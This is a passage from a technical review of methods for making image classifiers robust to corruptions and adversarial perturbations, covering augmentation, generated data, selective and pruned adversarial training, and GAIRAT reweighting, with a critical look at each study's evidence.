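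The new layer deserves some of the credit. Ordinary batch normalisation uses the same statistics for every image in a batch. The AugMax layer, called DuBIN, keeps separate batch statistics for original and augmented images, and it normalises half of the channels within each image separately. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tried it with AugMix on one of the networks:

| Method and normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
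|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary | 89.01% | 64.56% |
| AugMix, DuBIN | 89.74% | 65.02% |
| AugMax, separate batch statistics only | 89.60% | 65.06% |
| AugMax, DuBIN | 90.67% | 66.35% |

The full method beat ordinary AugMix by 1.66 and 1.79 points. When both methods used the same layer, the advantage fell to 0.93 and 1.33 points. So the search probably accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain on this network, though its benefit depends on a layer that can handle the more varied images.

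Accuracy on natural corruptions depended heavily on which augmentation choices were searched, and searching over all of them was worse than not searching at all. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of combining random choices with search on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix reached 62.7% and AugMax 64.0%, while adding PGD examples to AugMix gave 51.4%. Searching over the strength of the operations while mixing them at random gave 56.9%. Searching over both strength and mixing gave 38.7%, below the 48.5% from standard training, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.0% to 56.6%.

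AugMax also helped against a small spatial attack. When tested on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, a CIFAR-10 network reached 30.3% accuracy with standard training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax.

### Learned models of snow and haze

Rotations have a simple formula, but snowfall does not. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore trained a generative network on unlabelled images from two conditions, such as clear and snowy. The result is a function $G(x, \delta)$ that turns a clear image $x$ into a snowy one, where the settings $\delta$ control how the snow looks. They proposed three ways to choose those settings during training:

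- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes $k$ gradient steps towards settings that raise the loss.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws $k$ random settings and trains on all of them.

MRT and MAT concentrate on damaging variations, and MDA aims for diversity. All three can also train on the original image.

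MRT is close to worst-of-$k$ training, but its published pseudocode keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss over a whole batch, rather than the worst draw for each image. In a large batch, high and low losses mostly cancel out. If losses vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, choosing the worst of ten draws for each image raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing the worst of ten sets of draws for a batch of 64 images raises it by only about 0.2. In this form, MRT is much closer to random augmentation than its description suggests.

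Robey and colleagues tested MRT with $k$ = 10 on photographs of street signs. They learned $G$ from clear and mildly affected images, then tested on severe conditions. At the highest severity, MRT reached 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze. Ordinary training reached 60.9% and 47.5%, and PGD training reached 61.8% and 53.4%, even though both had labels for the mildly affected images and MRT did not. But the networks trained without MRT also didn't use $G$, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing damaging snow or haze from the benefit of having realistic examples of it at all.

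Realistic variation can help without a search. On 50 ImageNet classes, MDA raised accuracy over ordinary training from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightness changes and from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog. The experiment is a poor comparison of MDA with AugMix, because the AugMix networks scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness. That is worse than guessing among 50 classes and suggests a fault in training or testing. On fog, where AugMix worked, it scored 29.1%, compared with 24.6% for MDA.

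### Broad augmentation inside adversarial training

When the threat is small pixel changes, broad augmentation can't replace an adversarial search, because random variation rarely finds the damaging changes. Its effect on clean accuracy also doesn't reliably predict its effect under attack. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared three kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. MixUp lowered the ordinary error rate but produced the highest error rate under PGD attack. Adding images generated by a generative adversarial network barely changed the ordinary error rate but gave the lowest error rate under attack. Ordinary crops, rotations and colour changes did well on both measures.

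A developer can combine the two approaches by augmenting each image before attacking it. Three research groups tried this with several popular augmentations and found that none helped more than simple random crops. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made the combination work by adding weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses that average for testing.

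Their most successful augmentation was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it raised their largest network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 87.25%. The test combined attacks from AutoAttack with another strong attack. Both networks used weight averaging and adversarial training, so the difference comes from the augmentation. In a smaller network, robust accuracy rose as augmentation became broader, from 49.74% with none to 54.44% with random crops and 57.50% with CutMix.

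Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result through robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. Weight averaging works best when the network stays about equally accurate over many training steps but makes different mistakes. CutMix met both conditions. Three snapshots from one training run had similar robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Without weight averaging, CutMix and random crops reached about the same best robust accuracy.

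On the smaller network, MixUp gained only 0.91 points over random crops, while CutMix gained 3.06. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp's blending destroys fine local detail that a robust classifier needs, whereas CutMix leaves the detail intact within each patch. On SVHN, however, CutMix gained only about half a point, because the images often contain several digits and pasting in a patch can make them ambiguous. On the smallest network tested, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

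Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that augmentation can improve adversarial training without weight averaging. They separated the diversity of an augmentation from its hardness, meaning how difficult it makes the images to classify. Diversity tended to improve both clean and robust accuracy. Hardness improved robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy, and beyond a certain level it reduced both. Their method, IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), therefore uses a wide range of operations and limits their hardness. It includes a new crop that places the image content in more varied positions. Adding weight averaging improved the results further.

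### Generated images

Image generators can supply much more variety than crops and patches. Diffusion models, for example, start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. A developer can train one on the original dataset, generate millions of new labelled images and run PGD on them during adversarial training. The generator doesn't use the classifier's errors, so this is broad augmentation followed by a concentrated search with PGD.

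*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared networks trained on ImageNet with and without 4 million generated images. It also tested an alignment method, which adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

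| Network | Adversarial training | With generated images | With generated images and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Generated images raised clean accuracy as well, by 2.5 points on the first network and 0.9 on the second.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 was higher with more generated data. One network design reached 63.96% with 1 million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million. Another reached 66.41% with 20 million and 71.31% with 50 million, and alignment raised that to 72.03%. The networks with more images also trained for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

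Generated data may help partly because it is easy to classify, and better image quality may not be the main reason. Huang, Chen and Lin point to earlier evidence that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that a network trained on generated images needed fewer internal dimensions to keep its accuracy. If ease is part of the explanation, adversarial training benefits from many easy starting images to attack, and the hardest ones are not necessarily the most useful.

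The leading results on RobustBench combine the two approaches in this way. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or extra optimisation at test time, and Huang, Chen and Lin note that its competitive models all use adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with Huang, Chen and Lin's 72.03%. They used a larger network and also trained on attacked versions of generated images.

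### Counterexamples aimed at a shortcut

A diffusion model can also generate images that directly target a classifier's errors. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) used this to remove shortcuts. In one of its datasets, photographs of smiling faces usually had a copyright tag in the corner, so a classifier could learn to detect the tag instead of the smile.

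Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), changes an image until the classifier's prediction flips. A teacher then checks whether the relevant feature really changed. If only the copyright tag changed, the image keeps its original label, and the classifier retrains on it. If the smile changed, the image gets the new label. In ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, the label never changes and a fixed budget limits the search.

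For comparison, Bender and colleagues used the same diffusion model to vary images without steering it towards the classifier's errors. They measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the misleading feature, then averaged the four results.

| Dataset | Original classifier | Undirected variation | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with copyright tags | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
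| Blond hair, correlated with sex | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

CFKD does much better than undirected variation, but steering is not the only difference between them. CFKD's teacher in these tests was usually another classifier, trained on data without the artificial shortcut, so CFKD received information that undirected variation did not. Correct labels are essential to CFKD: when Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random decisions in a test on the artificial squares, accuracy fell to chance. The table therefore can't show how much steering would achieve if both methods had the same teacher.

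The quality of the search mattered too. With the same teacher but an older method for generating the counterexamples, accuracy stayed at the original classifier's 51.1% on the squares and 55.3% on the cancer images. On the smiling dataset, however, the older method did almost as well as the new one. The teacher can't make a useful correction when the search changes the wrong features or fails to flip the prediction.

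### When augmentations resemble the test

Just as adversarial training can overfit to an attack, broad augmentation can overfit to a benchmark. If the training variations look like the benchmark's corruptions, a network can score well without becoming robust to other changes. AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C for this reason, but operations with different names can still produce similar images.

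Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured this resemblance in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using a network's internal features to calculate how close each augmentation is to each corruption. Closer augmentations generally gave lower error on that corruption. They then built new corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, and several recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on them. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar corruptions.

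The problem also affects methods that search for damaging variation, such as one that trains on Gaussian noise and adjusts the noise parameters to raise the loss. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues removed the noise corruptions from Tiny ImageNet-C, this method scored 35.3% on the remaining 12, compared with 37.6% for AugMix and 38.7% for AugMax. In their ImageNet experiments, Robey and colleagues deliberately learned the model of snow from the same benchmark corruption they used in the test, although from different classes, so their results measure protection against a known kind of change.

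Overlap does not always inflate robustness, though. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained a classifier to spot products with missing or wrongly combined parts. For the test, they darkened some images and shrank others within the frame. They trained one version with augmentations covering the same ranges of brightness and size, and another without them.

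Adding the overlapping augmentations raised AUROC, the chance that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, from 93.2% to 94.9% on unaltered images and from 92.5% to 94.1% on the mixed test. The gains were nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.6 points, so the augmentations improved the classifier generally and gave it no special advantage on altered images. Without them, the classifier scored only 0.7 points lower on the mixed test than on unaltered images, although some of its other augmentations, such as blur and noise, may have helped.

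## Is it enough to attack only the most vulnerable training examples?

Standard adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven forward and backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one for the training step, while ordinary training takes one. Selective adversarial training could avoid much of this extra computation by attacking only part of each batch. Some of its developers also report that it makes networks more robust than attacking every image does, which is a stronger claim and harder to establish.

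### How the selection works

For each batch of $B$ images, a typical selective method does the following:

1. Pass the unaltered images through the current network and give each one a vulnerability score.
2. Choose a set $A$ of images, often 20% to 30% of the batch, that favours high scores.
3. Run PGD on the images in $A$.
4. Update the network on the attacked images in $A$ and on unaltered versions of the rest.

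Asante and colleagues write the training loss as

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i \in A} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin A} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)\right],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that PGD found and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the unaltered images. Ye and colleagues instead average the attacked loss over $A$ alone and add a clean loss averaged over the whole batch. If $A$ is a quarter of the batch, each attacked image then counts four times as much as in the formula above. Two selective methods can therefore perform differently even if they choose the same images.

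The selection starts over with every batch, so an image skipped in one pass through the data may be attacked in the next. If a developer attacks a random quarter of each batch, only about 0.3% of images are never attacked in 20 passes.

### Scores for choosing images

| Score | An image ranks high when | Main cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | the correct class gets a low probability | one forward pass, or a full attack if the loss is measured on attacked images |
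| Predictive entropy | the probabilities are spread over several classes | one forward pass |
| Margin | the correct class and its closest rival have similar scores | one forward pass |
| Gradient alignment | its gradient points the same way as the batch average | a separate gradient for each image |
| Local stability | the class scores change a lot under a mild augmentation | two forward passes |

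Predictive entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$. The cat photograph with scores 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 has an entropy of 0.71, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Entropy does not depend on the label, so if the photograph actually showed a dog, its loss would rise from 0.35 to 1.35 but its entropy would stay at 0.71. Ranking examples by entropy can therefore make a confident mistake look as safe as a confident correct answer.

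Ye and colleagues' margin rule also gives low priority to badly misclassified images. It samples images with weights of $1/(|M(x)| + c)$, where $M(x)$ is the margin and $c$ is a tiny constant. For four images with margins of 0.1, 1.0, 5.0 and −5.0, the chances of being drawn first are about 88%, 9%, 2% and 2%. The rule favors images near the boundary on either side, which are not necessarily the images with the highest loss.

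Gradient alignment favours images that resemble the majority. Suppose three images in a batch have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1). The average gradient is (0.75, 0.25). Each of the first three has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the average, while the fourth has 0.32. The fourth therefore has only a 10% chance of being drawn first, even though it is the only one that would give the model different information.

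### Targeted and random choice of the same number of images

Ye and colleagues attacked 25% of each batch and compared their two rules with random choice, a control needed to tell whether the score matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their methods also used random choice for the first two passes through the data, when margins are unreliable. They measured robust accuracy against PGD with 40 steps.

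| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27% | 11.55% | 98.98% | 0.00% |
| Random 25% | 71.28% | 30.23% | 97.37% | 88.98% |
| Gradient alignment, 25% | 73.48% | 32.19% | 98.26% | 90.77% |
| Margin-based, 25% | 79.32% | 40.25% | 98.11% | 91.25% |
| All images | 78.73% | 38.02% | 97.78% | 91.14% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing examples by margin beat choosing them at random by 10 points and beat attacking every example by 2.2 points. Choosing by gradient alignment beat random choice by only 2 points. The gaps were small on MNIST, where choosing by margin beat random choice by 2.3 points and beat attacking every example by 11 of the 10,000 test images.

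The CIFAR-10 result calls for caution, partly because the robust accuracies are low for this kind of network. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its predictions. It reached 51.83% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with the same perturbation budget, almost 14 points above Ye and colleagues' network trained on attacks against every image. A selective method that beats Ye and colleagues' baseline might therefore not beat a stronger one.

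The test may also have been too easy. Ye and colleagues say they will report AutoAttack results, but their tables contain only PGD results. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, whereas Asante and colleagues' undefended network fell to 0.00% under a 50-step attack with the same stated budget. If Ye and colleagues' attack missed some errors, all their robust accuracies are too high, possibly by different amounts. They also don't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

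Training time on CIFAR-10 fell by a modest 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53. Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction, and elsewhere they put the saving in attack computation at 50% or a factor of three. Counting passes per image gives a theoretical saving of nearly a factor of three: the method needs 3.75 passes (2.5 for the attack, 0.25 for training on the attacked images and 1 for the clean loss), while standard adversarial training needs 11. Evidently most of that saving did not shorten training.

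### Choosing images with unstable surroundings

Asante and colleagues use a simple classifier to prove that a large margin and a small loss at an image don't rule out steep changes in the scores nearby. At a distance $t$ from the image in one direction, the correct class scores $c - st$ and the other class scores 0. The margin at the image is $c$, and the classifier makes an error beyond a distance of $c/s$. With $c$ = 10 and $s$ = 1,000, the loss at the image is below 0.0001, yet errors begin 0.01 away.

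The same example shows that steepness isn't a complete measure either. With $c$ = 1,000 and $s$ = 1,000, the classifier is just as steep, but the nearest error is 100 times as far away. Vulnerability to attack depends on the ratio of the margin to the steepness.

Their method, Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training (AGAT), estimates steepness by comparing each image $x$ with an augmented copy $\tilde{x}$:

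$$s(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}.$$

Here $f$ gives the class scores and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The augmentations come from IDBH, and AGAT attacks the images with the highest values of $s(x)$. A second theorem shows that $s(x)$ can't exceed the greatest steepness in any neighbourhood that contains both images. A high value therefore proves that the classifier is steep somewhere nearby, but a low value is only weak evidence that it is flat, since one random augmentation will usually miss the worst direction. IDBH's flips and crops also tend to change an image far more than the attacker's budget allows, so the steepness they detect may lie outside the region the attacker can reach.

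Asante and colleagues tested AGAT on four datasets, averaging three runs. The figures are robust accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Dataset | All images attacked | Random 20% | Margin-based 20% | AGAT 20% | AGAT 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% | 93.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% | 37.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% | 18.74% |
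| Tiny ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% | 13.70% |

AGAT did better than attacking randomly chosen examples on every dataset, and better than full adversarial training, which attacks every example, on the three colour datasets. Its clean accuracy was also higher than full adversarial training's on those three, for example 74.40% against 73.87% on CIFAR-10 when AGAT attacked 20% of the examples.

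The margin column does not reproduce the 10-point advantage over random choice that Ye and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Choosing by margin was about 3 points worse than random on Tiny ImageNet and 2.6 points better on CIFAR-100. The two groups used slightly different networks and attacked different shares of the batch, but a large, general benefit from choosing by margin should have appeared despite those differences.

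AGAT's results need a similar independent check. The full-training baseline is even weaker than Ye and colleagues', and PGD is again the only attack, so gradient masking remains possible. On all three colour datasets, attacking a random 30% of the training images also gave robust accuracy about 1 to 1.5 points lower than attacking a random 20%. Attacking more images should not normally reduce robustness, so something other than the choice of images seems to be affecting these numbers.

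The timings are also hard to interpret. When attacking 20% of examples, AGAT cut training time by 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 56% on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number and size of training images, and AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. Most of the larger saving comes from the difference in full adversarial training, which took 18.7 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.6 on CIFAR-100. Choosing examples by margin took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, over five times as long as attacking every example, probably because of the implementation, since the margin score needs only a forward pass.

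Informed data selection, a 2022 method that Asante and colleagues also ran, attacks every image and then trains on those with the highest loss. Selecting images this way can't save time on the attack, whatever the implementation, because the scores require running the attack first. On CIFAR-10 the method took 24 minutes, longer than full adversarial training.

### Which images need the attack?

In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested more directly how useful it is to attack different images. They sorted each batch into three groups: outliers, which the network already gets wrong; boundary images, which it gets right until an attack changes them; and robust images, which it gets right even under attack. They then trained networks on MNIST, leaving one group unattacked and varying the number of attack steps on the other two.

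Attacking every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on the boundary images, no setting reached 40%. Leaving out attacks on the outliers, the images the network handles worst, did not reduce robust accuracy, and the best setting was about 1 point above the baseline. Without attacks on the robust images, the best setting reached 89.2%. This is good evidence, on an easy dataset, that most of the robust accuracy comes from attacking boundary images and that attacking outliers is unnecessary.

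Sorting the images this way took ten PGD steps per image, so it was useful as an experiment but didn't save time. The practical version of BulletTrain estimates the groups from the unaltered images, using whether the prediction is correct and how much the class probabilities differ. It runs the most attack steps on the likely boundary images and fewer on the rest. Hua and colleagues report that this made TRADES 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean or robust accuracy.

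### Robustness spreads to images never attacked

In the methods so far, any image may come under attack at some point. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, fixed the choice before training, so the network never saw attacked versions of the remaining images. They ranked the images by predictive entropy, using an ordinary classifier and averaging over its training. Their main tests used AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. These are the CIFAR-10 results when they attacked the highest-entropy images:

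| Training images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 40% | 89.7% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Half the attacks produced 96% of the full robust accuracy, and a tenth produced about three quarters. The network also keeps more clean accuracy when few images are attacked, and a developer can trade some of that accuracy for robustness. Using TRADES with 10% of images attacked raised robust accuracy to 57.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.0%.

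Losch and colleagues found that attacking the hardest training images worked much better than attacking the easiest. However, attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, at every share of attacked images they tried. Two other measures of difficulty gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. The researchers conclude that closeness to the decision boundary probably matters less than variety among the attacked images.

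Their experiments with whole classes fit that explanation. When they attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from practically 0% to 37.8%. Attacking only the cars raised it to 17.1%. Attacking a class that is harder to classify generally made the other classes more robust. Similarity between classes mattered surprisingly little, as robust accuracy on trucks was 53% after attacking cats but 35% after attacking cars. The effect weakens as the budget grows, and at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, robust accuracy on the other classes was only 12.0% after attacking cats.

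Attacking only the cat images, a tenth of the training set, produced 39.0% robust accuracy over all ten classes, compared with 52.1% for attacking the same number of hard images drawn from the whole dataset. So some robustness carries over to classes that were not attacked, but a developer who can attack only 5,000 images should not take them all from one class.

Attacking only a small set of the hardest examples can fail completely. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, attacking only the hardest 10% of images left robust accuracy at 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking the easiest 10% or a random 10% did not cause this collapse. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

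Losch and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to a new task. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, then kept its internal features and trained only a new final classifier on CIFAR-10. Attacking 30% of the CIFAR-100 images came close to the result of attacking them all, provided the attacked images had extra weight in the loss. When they attacked only 10 of the 100 classes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% if every image had equal weight and 30% if the attacked and unattacked groups had equal total weight.

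### Filtering with noise

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, used a much cruder test to find what they call the adversarially-prone subset. They randomly changed each pixel value by up to 60 (on a 0 to 255 scale), and separately drew a few grid lines across the image. If the predicted class changed in any of three tries, they added the image to the subset. They repeated the filter every four passes through the data, and it selected about 30% to 40% of the images.

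Noise this large is a reasonable filter. It far exceeds the 4/255 budget they used for attacks on CIFAR-10, but Ford and colleagues found that errors under large noise tend to indicate smaller damaging changes nearby.

| Dataset and attack method | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, subset | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 97.71% | 98.71% | 37.9 to 10.8 minutes |
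| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 86.10% | 85.46% | 49.7 to 25.1 hours |
| ImageNet, "free" adversarial training | 83.52% | 81.84% | 64.1 to 53.5 hours |

In the ImageNet figures, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. "Free" adversarial training saves time by reusing gradients from the training step to build the attack.

Gupta and Narayan did not compare their filter with a random subset of the same size, so these results can't show that the filter's selection was good. Given Losch and colleagues' results, a random subset might have done as well. They also trained on attacked images in only one step out of three and used ordinary training in the others, so part of the saving does not come from the choice of images. They do not report results under AutoAttack, which matters because training on a one-step attack can produce networks that resist that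 attack but fail against stronger ones.

### Dropping images altogether

Pruning methods go further and remove the unselected images from training. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) removed 60% of CIFAR-10 early in training. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.59% to 33.54% when the images were removed at random, and to 25.32% when equal numbers of low-loss and high-loss images were removed. On MNIST, the loss-based rule gave higher accuracy than random removal (70.11% against 65.50%), but its results varied by almost 8 points between runs.

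On CIFAR-10, removing only the low-loss images reduced both clean and robust accuracy far more than the other options did, so a network still learns something from easy images. Selective adversarial training keeps these images but leaves them unperturbed, so it should lose less accuracy than pruning, which removes them.

In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) instead choose a weighted subset of images to represent the whole dataset, with a combined gradient as close as possible to that of the full adversarial loss. They prove that, for convex losses, the gap to the best achievable loss depends on the mismatch between these two gradients. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), one image of each kind with weights 3 and 1 reproduces the total exactly, whereas gradient alignment would mostly pick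 copies of the same image. Choosing the subset requires attacking the entire dataset, but only once every several passes.

Li and colleagues tried a similar gradient-matching method, and another that picks the subset giving the best predictions on attacked validation images. Their CIFAR-10 results with TRADES include BulletTrain for comparison:

| Method | Images used | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Speed-up |
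|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 100% | 82.73% | 49.06% | none |
| BulletTrain | 100% | 84.60% | 47.93% | 2.16 times |
| Gradient matching | 30% | 75.67% | 42.19% | 3.01 times |
| Validation-based | 30% | 77.62% | 41.61% | 3.45 times |

BulletTrain cut training time by more than half and lowered robust accuracy by about 1 point. Dropping 70% of the images saved more time but lowered robust accuracy by about 7 points. These results are the best evidence here that selection saves computation, because the baseline is respectable, the attack is strong and a separate group ran BulletTrain.

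Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested keeping the unselected half in training unaltered. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. Attacking every example gave 83.14% clean accuracy and 41.39% robust accuracy. Training on the attacked half alone therefore seemed to make the network more robust than attacking every example did, with half the computation.

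### Fewer attacks or less training?

A smaller training set also means fewer training steps, which can raise robust accuracy by itself because long adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting. Dolatabadi and colleagues' results for a larger network on CIFAR-10 make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Images attacked and used | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
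|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | full number | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| Selected half | full number | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
| All | half as many | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Selected half | half as many | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Using all the images for fewer passes was faster than selecting half of them for the full number of passes, and gave better clean and robust accuracy. Adding selection to the shorter training halved the time again, with no change in robust accuracy and a loss of 2.5 points in clean accuracy.

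Halving the length of full training raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points. That is more than Ye and colleagues' method (2.2 points) or AGAT (2.4 points) gained over full training on CIFAR-10. Until someone repeats those comparisons against full training of the best length, with AutoAttack as the test, the case for attacking only some images rests on the time it saves.

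## Does giving vulnerable examples more weight make a model more robust?

Reweighting makes some attacked images count for more when the network updates. It still requires attacking every image, so unlike selection it saves no computation. GAIRAT, the best-known method, appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six or seven points, but stronger attacks showed that it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Some later methods with gentler weights do better, though it is hard to tell how much the weights contribute.

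### The argument for unequal weights

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) bases its method, GAIRAT, on the limited capacity of networks. A network such as ResNet-18 can easily fit all the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training is harder because the network has to correctly classify every altered version of each image within the budget. After 100 passes through the data, networks of several sizes still made errors on attacked training images. Adding many more parameters reduced these errors only modestly, and a larger budget increased them sharply. If a network can't fit every example, the developer has a reason to prioritize some of them.

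The next premise is that some images are closer to the decision boundary than others. An attack easily flips the label of a nearby image but may never flip that of a distant one. As training proceeds, more images become safe from attack. GAIRAT's developers argue that these safe images then dominate the updates, and that robust overfitting results because the vulnerable images have too little influence.

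The last premise is that images near the boundary do more to shape it. The developers compare this to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples of each class. Suppose two cat images lie at −3 and −1 on a line, and two dog images lie at 1 and 4. The boundary goes at 0, halfway between the closest cat and dog. Moving the near dog from 1 to 2 shifts the boundary to 0.5, but moving only the far dog, from 4 to 40, leaves it at 0.

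This comparison is evidence that nearby examples matter, but not that they should get extra weight. Counting the near dog twice would leave the boundary at 0, because it depends only on the examples' positions.

The developers argue that extra weight is still useful even though cross-entropy already emphasises badly classified images, because adversarial training weakens that emphasis. A network that trains on high-loss inputs learns to avoid high losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images matter. They call this the blocking effect.

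Even if all of this is right, the conclusion holds only if safe images stay safe when training almost ignores them. There was already some reason to doubt that they would, since Kaufmann and colleagues found that removing low-loss images from training reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

### How GAIRAT sets the weights

GAIRAT begins with a burn-in period of ordinary adversarial training, because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned much. After that, it processes each batch as follows:

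1. Run PGD on each image for $K$ steps, usually ten.
2. Count the steps at which the network still classifies the image correctly. Call this count $\kappa$.
3. Turn the count into a weight, with low counts giving high weights.
4. Divide each weight by the total for the batch.
5. Update the network on the attacked images, multiplying each loss by its weight.

The weight before step 4 is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - 2\kappa/K\right)\right)}{2},$$

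where $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and $\lambda$ controls how many images get a high weight. With ten steps and $\lambda$ = 0, the weights are:

| Steps with a correct prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

An image that the network misclassifies from the start gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one that survives all ten steps. In a batch of four images with counts of 0, 5, 10 and 10, the first gets 67% of the weight, the second gets 33%, and the other two get almost none.

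On a large CIFAR-10 network at the end of training, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.73% to 53.76%. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point, from 86.62% to 85.49%. For the best network from each training run, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81%.

They also reported that a smaller network's robust accuracy fell to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which is designed to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. They attributed the drop to testing with a different attack from the one used in training.

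### What rescaling the scores revealed

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the loss that guides PGD. This changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the network's prediction for any given input, because the highest score stays the highest. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.89%, compared with the published 53.76%.

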